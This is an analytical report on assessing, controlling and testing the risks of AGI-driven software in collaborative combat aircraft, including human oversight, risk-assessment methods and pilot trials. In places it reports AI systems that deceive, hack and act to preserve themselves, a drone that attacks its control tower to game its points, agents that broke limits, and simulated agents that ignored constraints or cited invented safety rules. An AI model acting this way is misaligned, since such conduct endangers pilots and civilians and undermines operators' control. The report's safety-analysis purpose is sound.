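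Planning software resembles office agents more closely. In March 2026 General Atomics (2026) demonstrated what it called "Agentic AI" for tactical reasoning and decisions. The operator used cloud software in Virginia, and an MQ-20 jet stood in for a CCA. The jet operated under emission control, which limits signals that an enemy could detect. A fault in this kind of software might leave the aircraft flying well but following a bad plan.

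Scout AI, an American company, has gone further with smaller machines. In a test described by TechSpot, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) received a command and planned the mission. It passed tasks to models about a tenth of its size on a ground vehicle and several drones. Those models instructed the software that drove and flew the machines, and one drone carried an explosive charge to an unarmed truck. This arrangement is close to the layered one that seemed the most obvious way to put a general model into a combat aircraft. The similarity makes the evidence from office agents more relevant to weapons, although a test against a parked truck provides little evidence of how such models would behave in a war.

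Other agents support combat aircraft missions without controlling the aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force unit that experiments with CCAs are working on ARCADE, an AI assistant that analyses flight data and answers pilots' questions after a mission. ARCADE can't fire weapons, but if it left a near miss out of its answers, the pilots might apply the wrong lesson on their next flight.

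The assessor should list everything each program can change, including files, settings, messages and what the pilot sees. A program that can only move the aircraft's control surfaces needs different tests from one that can edit the rules for firing. Engineers may later connect the two for convenience, for example by letting the planning software adjust the flight software's limits in bad weather. Evidence about office agents would then apply to more of the aircraft.

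### Super-intelligence

In the 2022 study, super-intelligence risks arise when the AGI becomes too intelligent for people to manage. Suppose eight CCAs propose a plan to reach the launcher in which two fly away from it, one descends into a side valley and the rest wait. The fighter pilot has twenty seconds to approve the plan and cannot tell whether it is brilliant or a mistake.

"No longer manage" could mean that people can't understand what the aircraft is doing, or that they can't stop it. The pilot in the example doesn't understand the plan but can refuse it, and can recall the aircraft if something looks wrong. An aircraft that didn't respond to a recall would be far more dangerous, even if its plan were easy to understand.

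Müller and Snell (2026) find the wider debate similarly vague, arguing that even people who write at length about losing control of AI seldom establish what control is. They base their own working definition on the "setting and getting of goals". By that definition, a pilot who sets the goal of protecting the transports and the people in the valley could keep control without understanding the plan, as long as the aircraft achieved that goal. But the pilot might learn only after the attack whether it had.

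A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof that an AI writes in a suitable formal language, but nobody has an equivalent check for the claim that a convoy is hostile or that a feint will fool the enemy. An aircraft's plans could therefore become too complicated to verify long before the aircraft surpassed people in general intelligence.

The 2026 taxonomy of agent benchmarks supports this more gradual picture. It describes people as less able in practice to monitor, understand and correct agents as the agents become more capable and gain access to more tools. Assessors can study that decline now, for example by giving pilots increasingly complicated plans, some with a serious flaw, and finding the point at which pilots no longer catch the flaws in the time available.

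Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the assumptions behind claims that AI threatens human existence. They think this speculation harms the regulation of present-day AI, and want attention to move from the worst possible consequences to how organisations and societies use the technology. For an air force, this would mean spending less time on whether an aircraft could threaten human existence and more on who approves its software updates.

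Their advice conflicts with that of Salmon's team less than one might expect, since analysing broken nodes and analysing broken links are both ways of studying the organisation around the aircraft. Salmon's emphasis has also shifted. In UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (February 2025), he argued that the debate over whether AI is truly intelligent was a distracting side issue, because existing systems behaved in unexpected ways, including deceit, hacking and acting to preserve themselves. He also expected AGI sooner than most people thought, whereas the team's project page gives 2050 as the consensus.

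Salmon is right that assessors don't need to settle what intelligence is. But it would be a mistake to drop super-intelligence from an assessment for being speculative, because AI is improving fast and combat aircraft stay in service for a long time. A jet that enters service in 2030 could still be flying in 2055 with software that doesn't exist yet. It makes more sense to keep the category and divide it into specific risks, with separate tests for when the pilot cannot check the plan and separate safeguards for when the aircraft ignores a recall.

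### Over-control

The abstract of the 2024 study does not define over-control, and the term could describe two opposite problems. People might control the aircraft too tightly. For instance, if headquarters forbade a CCA to change its route without permission, the aircraft could fly into range of a missile battery while waiting for an answer. Or the aircraft might control people too much. It could decide which messages reach the pilot and when, until the pilot was mostly following the aircraft's schedule.

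Anyone who uses the five categories has to say which of these they mean, because fixing one can make the other worse. Giving the CCA more freedom to change its route would protect it from the missile battery, but would also give the pilot less control over where the aircraft went.

A dispute in early 2026 shows how hard it can be to agree on when limits are excessive. By HFES's account, the US government pushed the AI company Anthropic to let the military use its models without constraints. Anthropic held that the technology was not suitable for autonomous operations or mass surveillance. The government then ended its contracts and labelled it "a supply chain risk". HFES sided firmly with Anthropic and called the government's response reckless. A defence official could reply that a supplier should not decide what an elected government's forces may do. That is a serious argument about authority,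 but it has no bearing on whether the software is reliable.

The software supplier, as well as the air force, may set limits on what a combat aircraft can do. If a supplier has trained a planning model to refuse certain tasks, the pilot needs to know before the mission. A refusal during an attack might look like a fault, and the pilot could waste seconds repeating the order.

### Enfeeblement

Enfeeblement is the loss of skill that the colonoscopy studies looked for, and their results were mixed. In the mission to the valley, planning may be the skill most at risk. If software wrote every plan for five years, a squadron could have commanders who had never planned an attack themselves, despite having approved thousands.

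HFES warns that sustained reliance on AI can erode people's skills and make them less able to intervene. Enfeeblement can therefore turn a small failure in another category into an accident. Suppose the software makes ten serious mistakes a year and experienced pilots catch eight, so two get through. A few years later, the software makes only five, but the pilots are out of practice and catch two, so three get through, one more than before.

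An air force that tracked only the software's mistakes would see steady improvement. It would also need to record how many of those mistakes the pilots caught. This gets harder as the software improves, because there are fewer real mistakes to count, so the squadron in the example would have to plant some.

Gemma Read, a member of Salmon's team, raised a similar worry in 2023 when she asked whether an AGI that protected people and removed every challenge from their lives would also remove their opportunities to learn, and perhaps their sense of purpose. Her question goes well beyond an assessment of one aircraft, but an air force that needs people to spend years supervising software should consider whether capable people will want the job.

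### Ten researchers who disagreed

The five categories come from a team that took AGI seriously from the outset. Other human factors researchers were less convinced. In 2023, ten of them separately answered in writing the same questions about the risks of AGI and what their profession could do about them. The group was not a neutral sample, since six of the ten had also worked on the combat aircraft, but their answers differed considerably.

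Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University, who studies teamwork between people and AI, denied that AGI was possible. She argued that people and AI are intelligent in different ways and that neither can replicate the other, just as people can't match a dog's sense of smell. She wanted developers to build narrow AI that either does dull, dirty or dangerous work or complements what people can do. She thought the risks of AGI, if it did arrive, would depend on how people used it, as with guns or aeroplanes.

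The breadth of today's general AI models is strong evidence against her main claim. Her point that AI and human intelligence differ has held up better and is useful to assessors. A CCA's software that can find a hidden launcher every pilot would miss may still make a mistake that no pilot would make. Progress in AI also hasn't settled whether a combat aircraft should have general abilities. An air force could still decide that narrow software is good enough for a job and easier to test.

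Mary Cummings of George Mason University, who worked on the fan-out experiment with four simulated aircraft, was more worried about people who believed AGI had already arrived or was only a few years away. She pointed to Tesla drivers who climbed into the back seat because their cars could sometimes drive themselves. She considered ChatGPT unquestionably narrow and brittle, and thought its fluency led people to trust it too much.

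The description of ChatGPT is outdated, and expecting AGI within a few years is no longer naive. Her concern about overtrust still holds because it did not really depend on AI being weak. As software improves, people have better reasons to trust it and see fewer of its mistakes. They may also transfer trust from one system to another. A pilot who uses an excellent AI assistant on a laptop may expect the same competence from a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), even though a different company may have written the aircraft's software for a different purpose.

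Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham, another of Salmon's co-authors, doubted that alignment could remove the risks of AGI. Many approaches to alignment treat human values as quantities a machine can maximise, and he did not believe people could state their values clearly or consistently enough for that. He expected an arms race, in which people write down a value, the AGI finds a way around it, and people write another. The drone that loses points for killing its operator and then attacks the tower illustrates his argument.

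It is not yet clear whether Baber is right. The agents that broke limits in 2026 show that developers have not solved the problem, but it may still be solvable. Baber also suggested using the "values and priority measures" level of the abstraction hierarchy to capture what matters in a particular kind of work, so that people would judge the consequences of an action in context instead of by a universal score. This is reasonable for a planned attack, which a commander and a lawyer can discuss beforehand, but it is harder to see how it would work when a CCA has two seconds to decide whether to turn away.

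Neville Stanton, who developed the broken-links method, expected AGI to amplify the known risks of automation, such as those Bainbridge described. He thought the size of these risks would depend on how intelligent the AGI was and how closely people connected it to other systems. In his view, a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity if it were connected to other systems but might be harmless on its own. He also noted predictions that AGI was 50 to 100 years away or would never come, which now look far too cautious.

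His point about connections is useful because engineers can control them. An air force can't easily limit how intelligent the best available model will be in 2035, but it can decide whether the model on one aircraft may send instructions to the others, or whether a model in a distant data centre may change the targets of a whole squadron. The trend so far is towards more connections, with cloud software, several aircraft per pilot and control that can pass between services.

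The evidence on how people supervise automation supports Stanton's view that much of the danger is familiar. But a year later he and his co-authors described goal alignment and super-intelligence as things that safety management had never encountered, which is hard to fully reconcile with that view. To help decide between the two positions, researchers could give practised operators clear displays, enough time and independent evidence, then ask them to supervise an AI planner in a simulated mission. If serious failures nearly disappeared, the problem would mostly be the familiar one of poor support for operators. If the planner still got around the operators' limits, better displays and training would not be enough.

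## Checking whether a risk assessment can be relied on

An air force that has commissioned a list of several hundred risks has to decide whether to base an aircraft's design on it, even while researchers disagree about AGI. To decide, it needs to know whether other analysts would have found the same risks and whether these are the right ones.

A risk assessment method is reliable if it gives the same list of risks when different analysts apply it to the same system, or when one analyst applies it twice. It is valid if the risks on the list are real and no important ones are missing. Analysts can agree and still be wrong. For example, if two analysts both forget that ground crews refuel the aircraft, their lists may match, but both will be missing the danger of working beside an armed jet.

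Specialists in human factors, or ergonomics, have been slow to test their own methods. *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods* returned to a challenge to report how well the methods perform, which was by then more than 15 years old. Books about the methods had changed very little in that time.

### Scoring a list of risks

Suppose an analyst uses STPA, the search for unsafe commands, on ten commands for a CCA. The analyst applies five tests to each command, which gives 50 cases to mark as dangerous or harmless. A team of experts has already marked the same cases.

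| | Experts: dangerous | Experts: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst: dangerous | 12 hits | 6 false alarms |
| Analyst: harmless | 8 misses | 24 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of the experts' risks that the analyst found, 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless boxes that the analyst marked as dangerous, 6 ÷ 30, or 0.20. Researchers combine all four numbers in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where H is hits, M misses, F false alarms and C correct rejections:

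MCC = (H × C − F × M) ÷ √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

In this case, it is (288 − 48) ÷ √(18 × 20 × 30 × 32), or 0.41. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the two sets of answers are unrelated. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) calls 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong. To measure reliability, researchers repeat the calculation but replace the experts' answers with a second analyst's, or with the first analyst's answers from a month later.

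The MCC depends heavily on correct rejections, which are the hardest to count. If the form had 150 more boxes that nobody would mark, the MCC would rise from 0.41 to 0.59 even though the analyst found the same risks. A free-form list has no boxes, so someone has to decide how many harmless possibilities the analyst rejected. Anyone comparing two methods should therefore ask for the hits and misses as well as the MCC.

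### What the trials found

Adam Hulme, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues tested three methods in this way: STPA, the broken-links method EAST-BL, and the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS). Clare Dallat developed Net-HARMS in *More than People, Equipment and Environment* (2018) for organisations that run outdoor activities, and tried it on a five-day camping and rafting programme. Dallat found that existing methods focused on the activity and so missed risks that began in planning.

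Analysts using Net-HARMS draw a network of tasks and use a standard list of failure types to identify how each task could go wrong. These possible failures are called task risks. The analysts then consider how each failure would affect linked tasks, which gives them emergent risks. For a CCA, a task risk might be that the ground crew loads last month's software. The aircraft would still fly, but if the briefing officer has told the pilot about the new version, the pilot may expect the aircraft to request approval before it changes course, which the old version doesn't do.

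In the trial, three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. They found the most risks with STPA, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them. STPA's longer list was therefore not evidence of greater accuracy. The researchers still thought the methods would be worth using once improved. Stanton helped create EAST-BL and Salmon helped create Net-HARMS, so they had no obvious motive to make the results look bad.

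The 2023 trial, from the same research programme, gives a better idea of where analysts disagree. It tested three methods for explaining past accidents. Thirty practitioners and researchers analysed the 2018 crash of Uber's self-driving test car twice, four weeks apart. They had training, a practice case and an hour for each method. The organisers also gave them the contributory factors, so they only had to place each factor in the system and then link or classify it.

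Even so, their two analyses agreed with an average MCC of 0.47 to 0.49, depending on the method. They were least consistent in the links they drew. With AcciMap, a diagram of causes at different levels of a system, an average of 36% of the links from the second analysis matched links from the first. Risk assessors usually have to think of the risks and draw the system themselves, so their repeated analyses would probably agree even less.

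Agreement between different people varied more by method. Among ten of the more experienced participants, the median MCC was 0.31 for AcciMap, 0.34 for a newer method called AcciNet, and 0.49 for STAMP-CAST, which Leveson based on the same theory as STPA. The paper therefore recommends STAMP-CAST, particularly for people who work alone or in small teams. The advantage may be real, but with STAMP-CAST participants had only 17 factors to place, compared with 37 for AcciMap, and were given a finished control diagram. The 90 comparisons for each method came from only ten people, with every pair counted twice, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 independent comparisons.

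### Whether analysts need to agree

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the risks that participants identified with those in an expert analysis, which Dallat and Salmon had mostly done. Individuals did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the lists within each group. Experts then looked at the false alarms, the risks that participants had listed but the expert analysis had not, and thought that some might be credible.

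That last result undermines the validity scores in these trials, because they measure only agreement with experts. An analyst who notices a risk the experts missed loses marks for it. If three of the six false alarms in the STPA example were real risks, the analyst's MCC would rise from 0.41 to 0.56 with no change to the list.

Salmon has argued that disagreement between analyses can be useful. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, written with Read and colleagues, he describes how front-line staff, managers and regulators produce entirely different analyses because each knows a different part of the system, and how together they cover far more of it. Stanton is stricter in the same article, asking why anyone should take the profession seriously if it doesn't know whether its methods work. But he accepts that high reliability may restrict the range of ideas when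 people use a method creatively.

The best reply to Salmon, from the 2023 trial's report, is that pooling analysts' lists also pools their false alarms. If three analysts independently each find half of 20 real risks and wrongly mark a fifth of 30 harmless possibilities, each analyst's list has 10 real risks and 6 false ones. The pooled list has about 17 or 18 real risks and 15 false ones.

This trade-off is usually worthwhile while an aircraft is still being designed. The design team can investigate and discard nine extra false alarms in a few days, whereas a missed risk may go into service. After an accident, agreement between analysts matters more, because a false cause can lead to an expensive and useless remedy. Pooling also helps much less when the analysts think alike. If all three assume that the pilot can always reach the aircraft by radio, none will look for what happens when the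 pilot can't.

Gemma Read offers another defence in the same article. She thinks it may be wrong to hold methods for understanding a complex system to the standards of a test that measures something such as fatigue. On this view, an analytical method is reliable if analysts collect their data in the way its underlying model requires. That standard is reasonable for research but not enough for an air force, because analysts can follow every step correctly and still miss a fatal failure.

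### Conventional methods under the same scrutiny

Engineers are more familiar with conventional methods, but this is not evidence that the methods are accurate. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the work of two English hospital teams that had used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find out what could go wrong with two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, 13 were of types that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

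The incidents had happened before the teams began work, so the teams had overlooked problems already on file in their own organisation. A method such as STPA, which asks what happens if an action doesn't take place, might have prompted them to think of missed doses, but reading the incident reports would have been simpler.

FMEA teams also commonly rank failures by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Shebl and colleagues explain that this is mathematically unsound because the scores only show order. A severity of 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. On a CCA, a rare attack on friendly troops might score 10 × 1 × 5 = 50 and a frequent but trivial alert 2 × 9 × 5 = 90, so a team using this ranking would fix the alert first.

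Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the process industries. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* explains that analysts divide a process into parts and use guide words to look for deviations. For the picture that a CCA sends its pilot, the guide words "no", "late" and "other than" would lead them to consider a missing picture, an old one and a picture of the wrong vehicle. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* warns that a version of HAZOP for robots depends on an accurate model and on the analyst's judgement, and can produce an unmanageable number of deviations. The systems methods have the same weaknesses.

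Fault tree analysis estimates the probability of an accident by working back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a CCA mislabels one lorry in five as a launcher, and a pilot fails to notice one wrong label in four. If the two mistakes are unrelated, multiplying these rates gives a wrongly approved attack for one lorry in 20. But if the blurred pictures that cause the software's mistakes always misled the pilot too, the true figure could be as high as one in five. For a new aircraft, nobody has the data to choose between these figures.

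Neither old nor new methods have clearly done better in direct comparisons. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held three one-day workshops on automated mining, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Participants tried FMEA with an added criticality ranking, STPA, HAZID (a traditional facilitated discussion of hazards) and SAfER, in which analysts consider the ways people might make a decision, such as following a procedure, copying a colleague or guessing. All four methods produced similar information.

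Participants rated SAfER the most effective, at 3.96 out of 5, and FMEA the least, at 3.70. That gap is tiny for such small groups, and the ratings measure what participants thought of the methods, not how many real hazards they found with them. Their comments are more useful: they found HAZID the easiest to learn but said it relied on people who knew what had gone wrong before, which makes it hard to use on a new system. SAfER could add to an assessment of a CCA by making analysts consider, for example, the risk that a pilot approves an attack because the previous nine were fine.

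Research on autonomous ships favours STPA more clearly. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* reports that STPA met every criterion in a review of 29 methods, including whether a method can be used early in development and whether it can handle changes in the level of autonomy. Both matter for a CCA. But these criteria describe what a method is designed to cover, and an analyst could still apply it badly. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* lists several other comparisons that recommended combining STPA with an older method.

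### What accident records can add

Accident investigators often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to sort the human causes of accidents. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them likely, supervision, and the organisation. Salmon and colleagues count it among the older methods that have known limitations but remain popular with practitioners.

Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) used HFACS to study 221 mishaps with American military uncrewed aircraft over ten years, and found human causes in more than half of them. In an earlier review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004), Kevin Williams found that human factors were involved in 21% to 68% of accidents, depending on the type of aircraft. The types differed so much in design that they had different kinds of accident.

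That range is too wide to justify applying a single percentage to a CCA. People on the ground also flew or closely directed most of the older aircraft, so their records don't cover fighter pilots supervising four aircraft or software that proposes targets. The records are still useful for tasks that will remain, such as handing over control or coping with a lost radio link. They can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, even when they can't show how often it will happen in the new aircraft.

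For an aircraft with no service record, the methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Most useful for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Cameras, radios and other parts with known failure rates | Harm when every part works |
| HAZOP | Deviations from a planned process | Deviations in anything left out of the model |
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures behind a known type of accident | Accidents nobody has thought of |
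| Accident records | Tasks that resemble present ones | New tasks |
| Broken nodes | Conflicts between goals | Problems of timing |
| Broken links | Missing information | Good information used for a bad goal |
| STPA | Unsafe or conflicting commands | Patterns in an AI's mistakes |
| Net-HARMS | Knock-on effects between tasks | Tasks left out of the network |

An assessor with time for only two methods could use STPA for the team of people and aircraft and FMEA for the hardware. Broken nodes is also worth adding if the software can choose how to pursue its goals. A modest method is better than an ambitious one if people are more likely to finish it, because lack of time can stop an analysis. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 analyses over six months and completed eight. Seven of the others failed because participants had no time.

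### A long list with no end

None of these methods has a sound rule for when to stop looking for risks. Checking every link in a network doesn't rule out risks outside it. The length of the list also depends partly on how finely the analysts divided the information, as with MILTON.

A second team can give a rough idea of how many risks have been missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in the next catch. To apply this to risks, suppose one team finds 30 and another finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the risks, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 in total. The teams have found 36 between them, so about four remain unidentified.

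This estimate is probably too low. Both teams find the obvious risks, so their lists overlap more than they would if all risks were equally easy to find, and neither team finds risks that conflict with an assumption they share. The estimate is more useful as a warning that the teams may have missed many risks. If the lists had only six risks in common, the same calculation would give a total of 120, and the teams would have good reason to keep looking.

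The hardest problem is that a future aircraft has no accidents to compare with a list of predicted risks. Researchers can do much better when a system already exists. In *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)*, Stanton, Harris and colleagues compared predicted errors with those reported during approach and landing in a highly automated airliner, and their method outperformed three others. Until an AGI-based combat aircraft flies, assessors can compare their list with other people's opinions, similar systems and simulations.

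Defenders of these methods reply that they are meant to find risks early, not to predict how often they will occur. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), an MIT thesis on automated high-speed trains, used STPA to find dangers that could arise without any component failing, such as a train leaving with a passenger caught between it and the platform doors. It argues for doing this analysis at the concept stage, before design changes become more expensive. A designer can add a sensor to guard against such an accident without knowing how often it would happen.

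This answers the complaint about missing probabilities well, but it is a poor answer to the complaint about missed risks, because a method for finding risks early has to find them. It also doesn't help an air force that can afford to deal with only 20 risks out of 300. The air force will have to judge likelihood in some way when it chooses those 20, and it is better for the assessors to write down a rough range and their reasons than to let a budget officer guess.

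### A practical check

The first step is to have people who have not seen the risk assessment do a second one. *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis* describes a good way to do this. A hospital in Singapore that was planning a home dialysis programme and a hospital in London with decades of experience in home dialysis each carried out an FMEA, then adjusted the results together. For a combat aircraft, one team might come from the CCA programme and the other from a drone squadron or an air traffic control centre. The teams should compare their assumptions before merging their lists of risks, because different assumptions may explain many of the differences between the lists.

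An outside list can then help both teams look for gaps. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) sorts the risks of people working with AI into six clusters: misjudged trust, mental burden, gaps in accountability, loss of skill, misaligned goals, and anxiety and stress caused by AI. The clusters come from a review of other research, and nobody has tested whether they predict failures. But two, accountability and stress, have no obvious place in the five categories that Salmon's team used for combat aircraft. Assessors who adopted those five could easily forget to ask who is accountable for a wrong attack, or how operators cope after years of approving attacks.

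The analysts should also compare their list of risks with incidents in similar systems and count how many they had foreseen, as Shebl and colleagues did. The test is fair only if they don't already know the incidents, so someone outside the team could collect 20 recent ones involving drones, missile defence and automated vehicles, and withhold them until the list is complete. If the analysts foresaw 12, they can study the other eight to learn what kinds of incident they tend to miss.

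Simulation can test a few risks more directly. The best candidates are those that could kill someone and that the two teams disagree about. The assessors should write down what would count as the failure before the first run, so that nobody can explain it away afterwards. One occurrence proves that the failure is possible in the simulator, but if 30 runs pass without it, it could still happen in almost one run in ten.

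Finally, every assumption needs a date on which someone will check it, and an event that would bring the check forward. For a CCA assessment finished in December 2026, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Risks to revisit if it changes | Next review | Review sooner if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every weapon release | Hurried or careless approvals | June 2027 | Commanders change the rules for firing |
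| The software does not learn in flight | Behaviour that testers never saw | September 2027 | The Air Force changes supplier |
| One pilot directs no more than four aircraft | Late responses and missed alerts | December 2027 | A trial uses five or more |

Each row also needs the name of someone with the authority to reopen the assessment. Otherwise the date will pass without a review, and designers will keep using a list of risks for an aircraft that has since changed.

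## Choosing risk controls and testing them

Updating a list of risks makes people safer only if it leads someone to change the aircraft, the software or the way people use them. For each risk worth dealing with, the assessor writes a requirement specific enough for a test to show whether the aircraft and its crew meet it. For example, testers can check "After an order to break off, the CCA must turn away within two seconds and show the pilot that it has done so", but "The pilot must stay in control" is too vague for any result to count against it. Designers, commanders or lawmakers then choose a control, and testers try to defeat it.

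### Controls on developers, in the AI and around it

In their 2024 study, Salmon and colleagues proposed three groups of controls for the risks that existing processes can't manage: controls on AGI developers, controls within the AGI, and controls in the wider sociotechnical system. The following examples illustrate these controls for a CCA.

| Group | Control | Who has to act | What could defeat it |
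|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The contract forbids software updates that the air force has not approved | Procurement officials and the supplier | Officials approve updates they have no time to test |
| Developers | The supplier reports every case in which its software exceeded a limit | Lawmakers and the supplier | The supplier defines "exceeded" narrowly |
| Within the AI | The software proposes a target only if two kinds of sensor agree | Software engineers | One decoy fools both sensors |
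| Within the AI | A separate program blocks any launch the pilot has not approved | Software engineers and testers | A later update lets the planning software change that program |
| Wider system | One pilot directs no more than four CCAs | Commanders | A squadron loses pilots and gives the rest more aircraft |
| Wider system | Pilots regularly practise on wrong proposals | Training staff | Pilots learn to recognise the planted ones |

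The US military's MIL-STD-882E ranks controls by preference. Designing the hazard out comes first, and procedures and training come last, because they depend on people remembering them under pressure. Controls on AI are easy to rank too high. An instruction telling a planning model never to propose attacks on lorries is closer to a procedure than a design feature, because the model could misunderstand it or find a way around it, as a person could. A small separate program that blocks the launch of such an attack is more like a metal guard over a switch, because it doesn't depend on the model following the instruction.

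The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) already orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This control should prevent a supplier from secretly altering a CCA's behaviour, but it would also prevent a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault from switching the software off. The contract would therefore need to name an officer whom the supplier could call at any hour and who could ground the aircraft that day.

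### One risk carried through to a test

Suppose the risk record reads: "The pilot approves a wingman's proposals without reading them, and a CCA attacks a civilian lorry." This form of automation bias could defeat the main safeguard on the aircraft's weapons.

The assessor can't set a pass mark without knowing how many wrong attacks the air force would accept, though commanders may dislike giving a number. Suppose that in every 1,000 proposals the software mistakes 20 lorries for launchers, and that the commander and the lawyers will accept at most one wrong attack. If requiring two sensors to agree removes half the mistakes, ten reach the pilot, who must catch at least nine. The requirement might then be: "While flying the fighter and directing four CCAs, pilots reject at least 90% of wrong proposals and accept at least 90% of right ones, within 20 seconds each." It includes right proposals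 because a pilot could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.

Catching 90% is demanding, given that the trained aircrew in Hurault and colleagues' experiment still misjudged a quarter of the drone proposals. Pilots may also be most likely to misidentify the same lorries that two sensors misidentify.

The air force chooses several controls. The supplier's contract requires every proposal to include the image, its age and the evidence for the label. The display shows the image first, and the pilot has to press "launcher", "other" or "can't tell" before seeing the software's label. If the pilot doesn't press "launcher", the CCA keeps watching and doesn't fire. The CCAs together send no more than one proposal every 30 seconds. Pilots take a short course in judging proposals, and commanders may not rate pilots by how many proposals they approve.

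With this display, the pilot can still infer the software's label from the request itself, because the CCAs send requests only about vehicles that the software has labelled as launchers. Engineers could hide the label by occasionally including a vehicle that the software has labelled as a lorry, though checking it would take some of the pilot's time.

In the simulator trial, 21 pilots who have taken the course each fly three 50-minute missions, with 100 proposals in each. Three of each pilot's 300 proposals are wrong, at random points, and the pilots don't know how many to expect. This error rate is close to the 1% they would face in service, and the trial includes 63 wrong proposals in total.

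The pass mark is no more than two misses out of 63. This seems harsh when the requirement allows one miss in ten, but with so few wrong proposals, pilots who weren't good enough could pass by luck. If each wrong proposal had a 10% chance of getting past a pilot, the probability of two misses or fewer would be:

0.9⁶³ + 63 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶² + 1,953 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶¹ ≈ 0.04

(There are 1,953 ways to choose two proposals out of 63.) Allowing a third miss would raise this probability to 0.11. With the limit at two misses, pilots who catch 95% would fail the trial about three times in five. A larger trial would be fairer to them. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but one careless pilot could be responsible for all three, so testers need to look at each pilot's results as well as the total.

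A failed trial might look good at first. Suppose the pilots accept 98% of the right proposals and praise the display, but miss nine of the wrong ones. Their logged time per proposal fell from about eight seconds in the first mission to two in the third. In seven of the nine misses, according to eye-tracking data, the pilot pressed "launcher" without looking at the picture. The extra step has become a habit, so the control has failed. In the other two, the pilots studied the picture and were still wrong, so they need better images.

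Telling these pilots to be more careful would probably achieve little. The air force could send them fewer proposals, have someone on the ground identify the vehicles separately, or reduce the number of CCAs, then repeat the trial with different pilots and different mistakes in the proposals. Pilots could also fail the trial in the opposite way, by rejecting every wrong proposal but also a third of the right ones. That would make lorry drivers safer but shift some of the risk to the crews of the transport aircraft.

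Before the trial starts, the air force should decide how it will respond to a failing result. Afterwards, the managers of a programme that is already late will have a strong incentive to lower the pass mark.

### Simulation, and a testbed for conflicting goals

Testing starts in simulation because it is cheap and mistakes there hurt nobody. Engineers can run the software thousands of times with no people involved, find where it goes wrong, and then include some of those mistakes in trials with pilots.

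Volkova's *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness* describes a testbed for finding cases in which an AI agent's goals conflict with its team's. Three AI agents carry out a reconnaissance mission as a pilot, a navigator who enforces limits, and a photographer who needs certain pictures. The simulation keeps its own record of what is really happening and logs every action.

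Testers change one factor at a time and hold the others constant. They can vary the AI's autonomy, the human operator's expertise or trust, or conditions such as fuel and communications. The testbed then detects problems in the log, rates their severity and scores the session across ten categories of risk.

The first results come from agents running on a single model, Gemma-4. Fuel level had the largest effects, reducing the risk of missed anomalies but increasing the risk of inadequate supervision by 54.7%. Volkova gives the reduction as 160.7%, which can't mean a fall in the number of missed anomalies, because a number can't fall by more than 100%. Volkova concludes that no single measure improves safety in every respect, and the fuel results support this. But only three of 22 comparisons were tested for significance, two involving fuel and one communications, so the similar opposing effects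 that Volkova reports for autonomy, safety alignment and operator expertise could be due to chance.

The agents' behaviour is more useful to an assessor than these percentages. Some chose efficient but unsafe routes and ignored the navigator's limits. Others followed the agreed route but took positions that stopped a teammate from doing its job, sometimes citing a nonexistent safety rule. A CCA pilot might easily miss the second kind of behaviour, because the aircraft would seem to be obeying and could give a plausible safety reason for its position.

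Volkova argues that such failures emerge from coordination, without anyone programming an agent to be hostile. But the designers gave each agent its own objectives, which could conflict with the team's. The testbed therefore shows what such conflicts can lead to, but not how often they would arise in a real aircraft. The human operator is also simulated, so the results can't show whether a real pilot would notice such failures. Testers could find out by adding a proposal with an invented safety rule to the simulator trial.

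### Flights with a safety pilot, then without one

In the next stage, the AI flies a real aircraft with a pilot aboard who can take over. VENOM, the American programme that modifies F-16 fighters for this purpose, reached this stage in 2026. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first aircraft was flying two years after the modifications began. According to DARPA, the equipment operates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can use a switch to alternate between human and AI control.

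The X-62A, an older one-off test jet also based on the F-16, has been tested against a real aircraft. In *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, Ryan (2026) reports that it used infrared sensor data to guide itself into intercept positions against a T-38, a crewed training jet. This is harder than intercepting a digital target because the sensor can lose the aircraft against cloud or sun.

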